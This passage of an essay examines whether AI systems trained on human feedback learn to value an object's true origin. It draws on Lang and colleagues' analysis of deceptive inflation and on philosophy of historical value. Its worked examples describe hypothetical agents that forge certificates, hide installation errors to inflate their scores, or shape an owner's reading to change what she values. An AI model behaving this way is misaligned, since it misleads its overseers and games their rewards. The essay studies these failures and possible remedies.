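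It would help more if evaluators knew that this particular agent always supplied copies with false certificates. They would then value its paintings at 1, and the false copy would score −1. Lang and colleagues show that the learned score matches the true value on average if evaluators know exactly how the agent behaves and reason perfectly about it, but consider these conditions unrealistic.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

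Lang and colleagues measure how far an evaluator's valuation exceeds the true value (overestimation error) and how far it falls short (underestimation error). Evaluators overestimate the false copy by 8.55 and underestimate the original by 0.45.

They then compare the behavior that earns the highest learned score with the behavior that is truly best:

- **Deceptive inflation:** the average overestimation error is higher, and so is the learned score.
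- **Overjustification:** the average underestimation error is lower, but so is the true value.

The false copy meets both definitions because it also removes the small underestimation of the original. Overjustification can also occur without falsehood. Suppose the agent can only protect the original, but may order an extra laboratory test that removes a little paint. The test raises the evaluators' confidence from 95% to 99%, so they value the painting at 9.91. After subtracting a total of 0.3 for the test and the lost paint, the learned score rises from 3.55 to 3.61, while the true value falls from 4 to 3.7. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting describing last week's work in detail and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

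They prove that the highest-scoring behavior must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, under three conditions:

1. The same history always gives the evaluator the same observation.
2. The highest-scoring behavior is not truly optimal.
3. The truly optimal behavior used for comparison does not also have the highest score.

The reason is simple arithmetic. On average,

learned score = true value + overestimation error − underestimation error

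If the learned score is higher and the true value is lower, overestimation must have risen or underestimation must have fallen. A rise in overestimation is called deceptive inflation here, and a fall in underestimation is called overjustification. The result does not require any intention to deceive. It assumes unlimited comparisons and training that finds the highest-scoring behavior, so it describes the direction training pushes a system, but not what every trained system will do.

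Their software-installing agent shows both effects. It earns 1 for installing graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, a toolkit for computing on graphics chips. Success adds 10 and failure subtracts 5. If the agent hides the error messages, a failed installation subtracts another 1 and leaves the same log as stopping after the drivers.

| Chance that CUDA installs | Evaluator's suspicion of a hidden failure | Truly best behavior | Behavior after standard RLHF |
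|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | Install with errors visible, worth 3.5 | Install with errors hidden, worth 3 but scored 4.5 |
| 10% | 90% | Stop after the drivers, worth 1 | Install with errors visible, worth −2.5 |

The agent hides its errors when the evaluator is more trusting. With the more suspicious evaluator, stopping early scores −4.4 because it looks like a cover-up, so the agent attempts an installation that will probably fail. Lang and colleagues calculated that hiding errors stops being worthwhile once suspicion exceeds 5/(5 + r), where r is the extra penalty for a hidden failure. This threshold is about 83% when r = 1. When they varied the penalty and the suspicion, the simulated agent changed its behavior exactly at the calculated threshold.

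These tiny simulations show how the problem arises but don't measure how common it is. The second setting does resemble a familiar problem with art. Most paintings have gaps in their ownership records for innocent reasons, and evaluators who treat every gap as a sign of forgery reward an agent for filling the gaps by almost any means.

### The pointers problem

This matters only if the owner wants to have the original, rather than just to believe that she has it. Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) argues that people care about the facts themselves, including facts they can't observe, rather than their own estimates of them. For example, someone may hope that a person who disappeared ten years ago is living happily, even if they never find out.

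In a later review of his post, Wentworth imagines paying someone to engrave names on a plaque aboard a spacecraft that will leave the solar system. If a worker removed the plaque at the last minute, the customers might never know, but they would not have got what they wanted. Like the owner's painting, the plaque matters because of what happened to it, which nobody can determine by inspecting it later.

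Wentworth also describes an AI system that learns values by asking people to rank pictures of possible worlds. People rank worlds low when the news shows mass graves, but they miss unreported killings. The system may conclude that people prefer killings to stay out of the news. A system that learns to supply certificates makes a similar mistake.

The problem is named for the difficulty of specifying what a person's concepts refer to, or "point to", in the world. Her values depend on things as she understands them, and some of those things may not exist. Wentworth's example is a person who wants ghosts to be happy. Provenance is usually an easier case, because Rembrandt either painted a canvas or didn't. The belief that a film star's sweater retains something of the star is closer to the belief in ghosts.

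Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, replies in the comments that designers shouldn't impose a general answer to such cases, because the right answer depends on how people would want to revise their own values. If someone's values all rest on pleasing her ancestors, and she learns that they aren't around to please, she might drop those values, keep them for other reasons or reinterpret them. Similarly, the owner of the sweater might stop caring about it or decide it was enough that the star wore it.

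Demski also thinks an AI system should act on beliefs the owner would endorse on reflection, as well as on her values. Otherwise it could value originals as she does and still throw out the wrong canvas because it relied on a detector she doesn't trust. Vanessa Kosoy argues in a review that such a system could still know more than the owner, because it can start from the same beliefs but have better access to evidence and more computing power. On this view, a laboratory test the owner has never heard of could change the system's assessment of her painting, in a way she would accept if she understood the test.

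The discussion also includes a short argument that behavior can't reveal whether someone values hidden facts. For any utility function u that depends on hidden facts, one can define

u′(observations, actions) = the average of u, given those observations and actions

A person who maximizes u′ makes the same choices as one who maximizes u. In the painting example, someone who values originals at 10 and copies at 1 makes the same choices as someone who values certified paintings at 9.55.

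A different question can separate those two people, and a developer could easily ask it. Would they let someone replace their original with a perfect copy, for a small payment, and then erase their memory of the deal? Someone who values only certified paintings should accept, and the owner who cares about origin should refuse. Her refusal would rule out the simplest alternative, that she values only certified paintings, but it wouldn't prove that she values origin, since u′ could include a dislike of making such deals.

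### Is misleading people simpler?

Alignment researchers have also discussed whether misleading people about the past might be simpler for a system to learn than pursuing what they value about it. If someone made a perfect clone of a person and destroyed the original, the world would look the same as before, but many people would think something terrible had happened. A system may not need to distinguish the clone from the original to predict what it will observe, because the clone behaves as the original would have. If the system has no concept of a value that depends on the past, it could more easily learn to convince people that the past was good than to pursue what they value.

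The argument concerns differences that never affect any later observation, such as the difference between an original and a perfect copy with no papers. One reply is that any useful model of the world has to remember the past. For example, a person who sees an apple in a kitchen and walks out still believes the apple is there. But the apple can affect what she sees when she returns, so the example does not address differences that never affect later observations.

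Another reply separates concepts that group things by their effects, such as "heat", from concepts that follow rules people made, such as "debt". Whether a man owes money depends on what he borrowed and repaid, even if he has falsely persuaded everyone that he paid it back. Ownership works much the same way. A system that has to deal with people has good reason to learn these rules, even where they make no difference to its physical predictions.

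The argument seems weak for systems built on language models. Their training text often mentions forgeries, heirlooms and debts, so they are unlikely to lack the concept. Misleading people also requires a model of what they believe, which may be no simpler than a record of what happened. But a system can have a concept without acting on it. If every certificate in the training data was genuine, then training rewarded protecting originals and collecting certificates equally.

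### Correcting for evaluators' beliefs

With information about how much evaluators trust certificates, a learner can infer that an original is worth 10 and a copy 1, instead of assigning 9.55 to anything certified. The agent would then correctly score 4 for protecting the original and −1 for the false copy.

But this works only if the reward calculation includes the fact that the painting is a copy. In Lang and colleagues' simulations, the computer has a full record of what the agent did, so it can apply the corrected values to the true history. But a reward model that receives only a photograph and a certificate still gives the two paintings the same score.

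More than one value function can also fit the same feedback. Lang and colleagues construct a case in which a value function fits all the feedback and accounts for the evaluator's beliefs, yet leads to worse behavior than ignoring those beliefs would.

Extra assumptions can sometimes settle what the feedback leaves open. Lang and Forré imagine a robot hand that presses a button on a two-by-two grid, while an evaluator watches from an angle at which the upper and lower squares look alike. Her feedback would be the same if she valued a press in one position at 1 and a press in its mirror image at −1. If the learner assumes that she values mirror images equally, her feedback determines all the rewards. This assumption is sensible for the button, but the painting's owner cares about a difference between two histories that look alike. A similar assumption about her painting would remove the ambiguity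 by making the original and the copy worth the same.

Lang and Forré require the learner's model only to "cover" the evaluator's, not to match it exactly. This means that it can represent every set of values and every pattern of feedback that her way of thinking allows. For paintings, a model with features for brushwork and certificates but none for authorship would fail this test.

### Pairs that differ only in true origin

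Developers could also train reward models on pairs of objects that are identical except for their origin. An evaluator would see the same picture twice and be reliably told that the painter made one canvas and a machine made the other. Some pairs should include misleading evidence, such as an original whose certificate burned in a fire and a copy with a false one. If the evaluator knows which is which and picks the original, the certificate is not what she values most. A model trained on enough of these pairs could learn to give weight to the origin and little or none to the certificate.

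The model learns from the statement of origin, so it will need an equally reliable statement for every new painting. An agent that is rewarded for a false certificate would also be rewarded for a false statement. The pairs can therefore teach a model how much origin matters, but they can't supply the facts about a particular object.

A related method makes reward models less sensitive to superficial differences. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, create variants of the answer that people chose, keeping its content but neutralizing features such as formatting, wordiness or tone. During training, they measure how much each change shifts the model's preference and whether it reverses it. Pairs that are very sensitive to such changes then count for less, with a weight of

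max(0.1, 1 − sensitivity)

This raised a small model's accuracy on the hardest part of RM-Bench, a test of reward models, from 41.3% to 50.0%, and a larger model's from 49.8% to 54.4%. But the small model's accuracy fell to 38.5% when the researchers measured sensitivity only once, before training. They acknowledge that their edits sometimes remove useful content.

A developer using this method would have to decide whether authorship is superficial. If the edits removed authors' names, the method would give the least weight to the pairs in which authorship mattered most. To preserve a value placed on origin, the developer could instead use edits that reword a label without changing its meaning. The model would then become less sensitive to the phrase "AI-generated" but stay sensitive to who made the work.

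### Scoring the process as well as the result

An agent that makes a false certificate usually leaves a record of it in its messages, payments or use of tools. An evaluator who sees that record can value the copy at 1. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) train a monitor to find deception anywhere in an agent's record of actions, and report less deception than with earlier methods.

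Monitoring doesn't have to catch every false certificate. The false copy has an advantage of 4 points, so the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection has to exceed 4. If evaluators detect half of the false certificates, any penalty above 8 is enough. If they detect one in ten, it has to be above 40. Since full records take a long time to check, Lang and colleagues suggest combining a few evaluations that use full information with many quicker ones that don't.

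However, the record covers only what the agent did. If a dealer attached the false certificate years ago and the agent buys the painting in good faith, its record looks the same as if the painting were genuine. Penalties could even discourage the agent from investigating, because if it questions the dealer and learns that the certificate is false, it can then be penalized for presenting it. The agent can avoid that risk by not asking, so developers would also have to reward reasonable checks.

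### Signed provenance records

Another approach is to make evidence of origin harder to fake. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes Content Credentials, an open standard for attaching a history to a digital file. A camera or editing program records how it made or changed the file and adds a cryptographic signature. If someone later alters the file or its history without adding a new signature, the signature check fails.

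In the running example, signed records can make honesty the higher-scoring choice even if they can be forged. Protecting the original scores 3.55, and a false certificate scores 9.55 minus a deduction for making the forgery, so honesty scores higher once that deduction exceeds 6. Records that raised the deduction from 2 to 7 would reverse the agent's incentive without any change to the reward model.

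By 2026, the standard had become stricter and more widespread. In February, C2PA (2026) announced version 2.3, which extends Content Credentials to live video and plain text documents and shows more detail about edits. The organization reported that more than 6,000 members and affiliates had live applications of the standard. *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026*, from the Content Authenticity Initiative, says that Google's Pixel 10 phone and a professional Sony video camera support the credentials when taking pictures or recording video.

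The rules for trusted signatures have also become stricter. According to Kaptur's *Content provenance grows up*, a company could once join the interim list of trusted signers by doing little more than emailing a certificate. Now only products that have passed a conformance program can produce signatures that validate as trusted. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists* says the interim list has been frozen since January 1, 2026. It also describes signed time-stamps, which let someone confirm that a signature was made while the signer's certificate was valid, even if the certificate has since expired.

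A valid signature still doesn't establish everything an owner wants to know. If someone photographs a copied canvas with a trusted camera, the photo's signature is valid, but it is evidence about the digital file, not about who painted the canvas. World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* notes that the standard is not meant to determine directly whether content is trustworthy. Most older objects and files have no signed record, so a model that treated a missing record as proof of forgery would undervalue nearly all of them.

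Campus Technology's *No Foolproof Method Exists for Detecting AI-Generated Media* (2026) describes a Microsoft study of signed provenance, invisible watermarks and digital fingerprints. Microsoft found that no single technology can reliably distinguish AI-generated from authentic media, and that relying more heavily on any one of them risks misleading the public. An attacker may try to make synthetic media look authentic or authentic media look synthetic.

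Provenance records can also expose people who need to stay anonymous. Masnick (2026) recounts a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS in which a documentary filmmaker wants to pass footage of corporate wrongdoing to reporters. Her software, which supports C2PA, asked for her name, email address and country at installation, and the records it attaches might reveal who she is. If a reward model gave higher scores to work with a signed history, it would penalize people like her for protecting themselves.

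### Asking the system what it knows

An agent that supplied a false certificate may have information that no evaluator has. If it reported this information accurately, evaluators would value the copy at 1 and the false certificate would no longer increase the agent's reward. Researchers call the problem of getting such information out of a model "eliciting latent knowledge". Lang and colleagues described it as unsolved in 2024.

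Training a model to answer questions about origin doesn't ensure that it answers truthfully. Developers can reward correct answers only about paintings whose origin they can check. On those paintings, a model that reports its own information gives the same answers as a model that predicts what evaluators will believe. Their answers differ when a false certificate has fooled the evaluators. Developers most need the truth in those cases, but they can't tell which answer to reward.

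Lang and colleagues add that someone would have to translate between the model's concepts and human ones. A model might represent a canvas's past in a way that doesn't distinguish a painting by Rembrandt from one by his pupils. Even a perfect translation would reveal only information the model has. If the model bought a copy that left no trace of its origin, the translation couldn't reveal that origin.

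### Stating the value in words

Developers can also write the value down, as they do in the principles that guide some AI assistants. A principle could read "An object's value depends on who made it, not on its paperwork." A written principle removes the need to infer the value from choices, and it separates origin from evidence of origin, which ordinary comparisons can't do.

In the comments on Wentworth's post, the AI researcher Richard Ngo asks whether plain English might solve the pointers problem, since an advanced system will probably understand well what people mean. Wentworth replies that the system must also do it. Suppose developers train the system to get him to press a button, and he promises to press it in return for the design of a fusion power plant. The system may understand exactly what he wants and still give him a design with harmful side effects that he won't notice until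 after he has pressed the button. Ngo considers this a separate problem of motivation, because the words have already identified the right concept.

Ngo's point is persuasive for authorship. "The painter made this canvas" is clear enough in most cases, and a language model that can explain what van Meegeren did wrong presumably understands it. But Wentworth's example closely matches the agent's situation. An LLM judge that applied the principle to a copy with a convincing false certificate would conclude that the painter had made it and would still value it at 9.55. Training the agent on the judge's verdicts would still reward forgery, because the judge would be wrong about who made the copy even though it valued the right thing.

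A written principle is more useful if it also governs the agent's own conduct. An agent that copied a painting has the information it needs to follow a rule against certifying the copy as the original. If someone swapped the original and a copy before the agent arrived and left no trace, the agent can't tell which is the original, but it can say so instead of certifying either one.

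## What would be lost if an AI system valued only what can be observed now?

An AI system that valued only present, observable features would replace anything as soon as a substitute looked better. It would swap a painting for a copy that was slightly easier to clean, and it would treat friends, forests and heirlooms the same way. Its rule would be:

replace A with B if v(B) > v(A)

Here v is the worth of the features someone can observe now. A person who also cares about the past adds a second term, h, and replaces A with B only if v(B) + h(B) > v(A) + h(A). For the painting in the earlier examples, v is 1 for both canvases, while h is 9 for the original and 0 for the copy. In art, a system that ignores h would mostly disappoint collectors, but h also seems to matter in friendship, nature and property, where ignoring it would do much more harm.

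### A friend and her duplicate

Suppose Maria's friend Jo dies in an accident abroad, and a company sends home a duplicate whose body, character and memories are exactly like Jo's. Nobody killed Jo to make the duplicate, so the case isolates the question of whether Maria still has her friend.

Matthes argues that love for a partner doesn't transfer to a clone because the clone lacks the couple's shared history. He draws on the philosopher Niko Kolodny, who thinks a shared history is itself a reason for love. Other reasons explain love for a particular person less well. If Maria loved Jo only for her wit, Maria should be willing to exchange Jo for somebody wittier. Saying that Maria loves Jo "because she is Jo" only repeats who Jo is. Their shared past explains why Maria loves Jo and not someone wittier, or a clone who seems to remember sitting with Maria in the hospital but was never there.

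Some people would accept the duplicate as Jo, because her memories and character have survived. Even this view usually relies on history. The duplicate has Jo's character because the company copied it from her, and few people would say that a stranger who happened to be exactly like Jo was Jo.

An assistant that ignored history would count the duplicate as a full replacement. If the duplicate answered messages faster, the assistant would rate it above the living Jo. It would also be willing to replace Maria to benefit her friends.

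### A restored dune

The philosopher Robert Elliot's *Faking Nature* (1982) makes a similar argument about landscapes. A company wants to mine sand dunes for rutile, an ore of titanium, and promises to restore them afterwards. Elliot asks readers to imagine a restoration so good that even a close inspection finds no sign of the mine. He still rejects the "restoration thesis", the claim that the new dunes fully make up for the loss of the old ones. People value a wild place partly because human activity has not modified it, and planting cannot give the new dunes that history.

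Elliot had in mind a real dispute over sand mining on Fraser Island. Australia's deputy prime minister had suggested that mining could resume once the public knew more about the restoration work. The commissioners of an environmental inquiry thought successful restoration was irrelevant if the aim was to protect a natural area. They wrote that even if the plants grew back, mining would destroy forever the impression of "a wild, uncultivated island refuge".

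Elliot limits this claim. He doesn't think everything natural is good, since diseases are natural. He accepts that turning barren land into something richer can be an improvement, that a restored forest has a lot of value, and that other considerations can justify a mine. He also says that fencing off a national park doesn't turn it into an artifact, because preventing damage, unlike repairing it, leaves the land's continuity with its past intact.

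A system that scored land by species counts and satellite images would approve mining the dunes if the restored dunes were likely to have one more species. To correct it, someone would have to specify a term for the land's history. Scoville (2013), in *Historical Environmental Values*, finds that defenders of historical views about nature still need to clarify which history matters, how it should guide decisions, and how much weight it should have relative to present qualities such as diversity. A reward model would have to learn answers to the same questions.

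### A gift and a theft

Ann has a bicycle on Monday, and Ben has it on Tuesday. If Ann gave it to him, it is his, but if he stole it, he should give it back. Ben has the bicycle on Tuesday in both cases, so a principle based only on who has what cannot distinguish the gift from the theft.

The philosopher Robert Nozick drew this contrast in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He called principles based only on the present distribution "current time-slice principles". Under such a principle, how equal the shares are may matter, but if one person has ten and another has five, it makes no difference which person has which. Under a historical principle, whether people are entitled to their holdings depends on how they got them. Nozick's own theory has separate rules for acquiring things that nobody owns, transferring holdings, and correcting past injustices.

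Nozick used this theory to argue against most redistribution. Many philosophers reject that conclusion, but they can still accept that history matters. Someone who favors high taxes and generous benefits also needs to know who earned a wage, who borrowed money and who has already paid.

In this case, history determines who should have the bicycle, not how much it is worth. Ann may be happy with another of the same model, so the value at stake doesn't require an irreplaceable object. A system that ignored history could learn the market price of every bicycle correctly and still have no reason to return Ann's. If Ben would get slightly more use out of it, the system would let him keep it.

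### Existing things and better ones

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen thought people have reason to keep valuable things even when they could replace them with something better. In *Rescuing conservatism* (2011), he distinguishes two ways of valuing a thing for more than the amount of value it has.

One loss would be the personal value an object has because of its history. Cohen had kept the same eraser for his whole academic career and would have hated to lose it, even if he could replace it with one of the same shape and dingy color. Matthes quotes him as saying, "I want my eraser, with its history."

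Cohen also thought a person could value something as the particular valuable thing it is, without any personal tie to it. Even if a picture was finished five minutes ago, there is a reason not to scrape off its paint to make a better one. This reason can be outweighed. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Cohen's *Finding Oneself in the Other* describes his bias toward keeping existing valuable things as non-absolute, and Cohen allowed that demolishing a building for a much greater one can be right and still be distressing.

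His bias changes the replacement rule to:

replace A with B if v(B) − v(A) > b

Suppose a household system replaces two of a family's 200 original objects each week with substitutes that each score 1 point higher. Every swap raises the total score, but after 100 weeks none of the original objects are left. If b is 5, the system makes none of these swaps, though it would still make one that gained 6 points.

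A system could apply this rule without knowing anything about the past, because it can observe which picture exists now. Once somebody has made the swap, the system needs to know the history, because the family's rooms look better than before and it can't tell what is missing from their present state alone.

Matthes thinks Cohen's second kind of value covers too much. If a child steals a bunch of wildflowers you have just picked, you can pick another bunch from the same field, and you have no particular reason to miss the first. Yet the flowers were beautiful, so on Cohen's view each had a value no other flower could supply.

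Matthes also denies that historical value always makes a thing irreplaceable. He defines an object as irreplaceable if no plausible substitute would be valuable in the same way. Someone who wants a guitar that Jimi Hendrix played can accept any of several, but someone who wants the one he played at Woodstock may have only one choice. An object can also be irreplaceable without having any historical value. The last umbrella on Earth would be an example, because people would still want it only to keep off the rain.

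Matthes thinks historical objects offer a connection with the past. Nobody can visit the eighteenth century, but the desk at which Jefferson drafted the Declaration of Independence was there. This connection matters only if the object's past is significant. A piece of lint that survived the Great Fire of London has a remarkable history, but that is no reason to care about it. Matthes also imagines a man who treasures everything he has ever touched. A reward model that gave every object a bonus for having a unique past would make the same mistake, since every object has one.

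### Lincoln's pen

These cases, like the example of Princess Diana's dress, depend on the idea that a thing can be valuable for its own sake because of its relations to other things. Korsgaard's *Two distinctions in goodness*, first published in 1983, argues that philosophers often confuse two questions: whether a thing's value comes from the thing itself or from something outside it, and whether people value it as an end or as a means. People can value a thing as an end even when its value comes from something outside it. One of Korsgaard's examples is a beautifully enameled frying pan, which people may value for its own sake, but only because pans have a use in their lives.

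Kagan (1998), in *Rethinking intrinsic value*, gives the example of the pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation. The pen was once extremely useful, but that use is over. Kagan suggests that it may now be valuable for its own sake because of what it was used to do, and that "the world is richer for the existence of the pen". An identical pen from the same box would not have this value.

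Tucker replies in *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat* that the pen isn't valuable for its own sake. Such value is supposed not to derive from the value of anything else, but the pen matters because it was useful, and it was useful because ending slavery was good. Tucker concludes that the pen has sentimental value. He may be right, but the classification makes little difference to a system that has to decide whether to keep the pen, because sentimental value also depends on the past, and the other pen from the box doesn't have it.

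A different objection comes from W. D. Ross, who held that only facts have value for their own sake (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value*, 2002). On this view, the value belongs to a larger fact, such as the fact that the pen Lincoln used still exists, rather than to the pen itself. Because that fact includes the pen's relation to Lincoln, its value can be intrinsic in Moore's sense, and philosophers don't need a special category for pens and dresses.

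Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen answer that if it is good that an untouched wilderness exists, that is because the wilderness is valuable, not the other way around. They also point out that it is hard to say which fact has the value. The valuable fact could be that the dress exists, that it continues to exist, or that nobody deliberately destroys it.

Neither view gives a reason to ignore history, because even on Ross's view the valuable fact is partly about Lincoln. But the two views suggest different behavior. If the value lies in facts of the form "a pen that signed a great law exists", a system could create more of it by having presidents sign each law with fifty pens. If the value lies in the pen, the system should look after the pen. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen think some valuable things call for protection or care, not only promotion.

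*Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) makes a related point about consequentialists, who judge acts by how good their results are. They can explain many of Cohen's cases by counting historical significance as a source of value, but it may still seem that people have a stronger reason to preserve historic things than to bring more of them into existence. A single score for each outcome would need an extra term to capture that difference.

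### If no experience changes

Many people think that only experiences matter in the end. On this view, if someone secretly replaces a painting and nobody's life ever feels any different, nothing has been lost. Martin (1979), in *The Concept of the Irreplaceable*, argues that utilitarianism cannot in principle justify preserving objects that are irreplaceable because of their history, and presents this as a limit of the theory. A utilitarian who cares only about experience can reply that an object's history alone gives no reason to preserve it.

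Elliot tests this view by imagining John, a man who loves wilderness. In one version, a captor connects John to a machine that gives him the experience of a long hike. In another, John walks through plastic trees that he takes for real ones. In the last, he walks through a real forest that someone replanted after strip mining, and he believes it has never been disturbed. John is equally happy in all three, but Elliot thinks he has been cheated each time because the world wasn't the way he wanted it to be, though he is cheated least in the replanted forest.

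The machine is the most convincing of the three examples. Many people would refuse to spend their lives in one, which suggests that they care about more than how things feel. The replanted forest is less clear, because someone could think John has everything worth having there and is merely wrong about a date.

The view also handles some of the other cases better than its critics may expect. On this view, the mine is bad because it kills animals, which had experiences of their own, and an undiscovered theft is usually bad because it deprives the owner of something she would have used. If the thief left an identical bicycle in its place, she seems to have no complaint except on principle. But most people would think the view gives the wrong answer about Jo. If her duplicate came home and nobody ever learned of the accident, Maria would feel no grief, even though she had lost her friend. The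 view can count the years Jo herself missed as a loss, but the duplicate's equally happy years would cancel it out.

Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, gives a more moderate account, in which people become attached to things that are part of their lives and breaking those attachments hurts. This gives a reason to keep an object that someone is attached to over one that nobody is attached to. The account explains Cohen's eraser well, including why an object of little value can matter so much. A system could also learn this reason from people's present reactions, without any record of the object's past. However, pain alone gives no reason against a swap that the owner never discovers, and would even give a system a reason to hide the swap.

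### If nobody is deceived

On another view, the only harm is the lie. If the owner knows her painting is a copy, nobody has wronged her, and she can enjoy it as a copy. This is close to Currie's position on faithful copies.

This view explains why museums can sell posters. On this view, a simple safeguard would be to require a system to announce every replacement. But many of the cases involve no deception. Elliot imagines that a council engineer needs to lay a sewage pipe where a fragile sculpture stands in his garden. The engineer openly offers him a replica that no expert could tell from the original. Elliot might think the replica better than nothing, but he would hardly accept it as full compensation. The mining company is equally open about its plans. Stealing the bicycle openly would be no better than stealing it secretly. The company that sent Jo's duplicate could enclose a letter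 explaining everything, and Maria would then know exactly what she had lost.

Openness about a replacement gives the owner a chance to refuse it. If she agrees after learning all the facts, there is much less to object to, mainly because she has consented. Telling her about the replacement is not the same as asking for her consent. Her consent also has limits when the thing matters to many people. For example, the owner of the last undisturbed dune may be happy to sell it, but other people value it too.

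The reason for a replacement can matter, as well as whether it is done openly. Light (1998), in *Restoration of Art and Restoration of Nature*, rejects Elliot's comparison with art forgery and argues that malicious restoration needs to be considered separately. Volunteers who replant a hillside that somebody else ruined decades ago are not faking anything, whereas a company might promise to replant a hillside to get permission to ruin it. A system that scored only the finished hillside would treat the two projects alike.

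### After reflection

The preference for originals might also disappear if people thought about it properly, and some of it probably would. Buyers who think a celebrity's sweater keeps something of its owner might stop caring who owned it if they gave up that belief. The man who treasures everything he has touched might also change his mind. Matthes himself says that calling something irreplaceable requires a reason, and that doing so without one is only an unjustified bias.

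But learning more can also make history matter more. Elliot describes a delicate carving that its owner treasures until he discovers that someone was killed so the carver could use the bone. The carving looks the same, but he no longer values it in the same way. Elliot also admired a stand of mountain ash for its straight, evenly spaced trees. He valued it less after learning that the trees were so uniform because people had planted them to replace a forest that had burned. In both cases, the person starts out caring about appearance and comes to care about origin. Property is an even clearer case, since it's hard to imagine people concluding after long thought that it makes no difference whether Ben stole the bicycle.

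If people reflected on their history-dependent values, they would therefore probably give up some, strengthen others and form a few new ones. A learner that copied people's present attitudes would copy their mistakes too, but to learn the attitudes they would have after reflection, it would have to predict the result of a process that nobody has completed.

The system would also have to choose the process by which a person's views are revised. Correcting a false belief is fairly uncontroversial, because the person wanted to be right about the facts, but changes of value are harder to assess. Suppose a long course of philosophy would persuade the painting's owner that only appearance counts, while ten years as a museum curator would persuade her of the opposite. Her conclusion may depend on which she does first, and neither view is obviously the one she "really" holds. A system allowed to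 choose what she reads could lead her to either. If copies cost less to look after than originals, the system would score better by predicting that she will stop caring whether the painting is an original, or by causing her to stop.

A system also cannot just make the replacement and see whether people get used to it. Matthes discusses evidence from the philosopher Dan Moller that people recover surprisingly well from a partner's death and tend to remarry quickly. This may mean that partners are more replaceable than people think, or that grief fades faster than the reasons for it. Either way, remarrying does not mean that a widow has accepted her second husband as a duplicate of the first.

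Developers can measure a small part of what reflection would change. They could ask people to value an original and a copy, correct any factual mistakes, show them the best arguments on both sides, and ask again some weeks later. Suppose someone values a star's sweater more than an identical one, but stops once she accepts that nothing of the star remains in the wool. The model should probably then stop giving the sweater extra value. If she still values her grandfather's watch more than a copy after the same process, there is no good reason for the model to override that preference.

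Replacing an object is usually irreversible, which matters when it is still uncertain whether the owner would prefer the original. Suppose a copy would save her 1 point in upkeep, and after reflection she would value the original either 9 points more than the copy or no more. Keeping the original is better if the chance that she would value it more is above one in nine, about 11%. This calculation leaves out a further advantage of waiting. If she keeps the original and later decides that the copy is just as good, she can replace it then, but if a system destroys the original first, she can't get it back.
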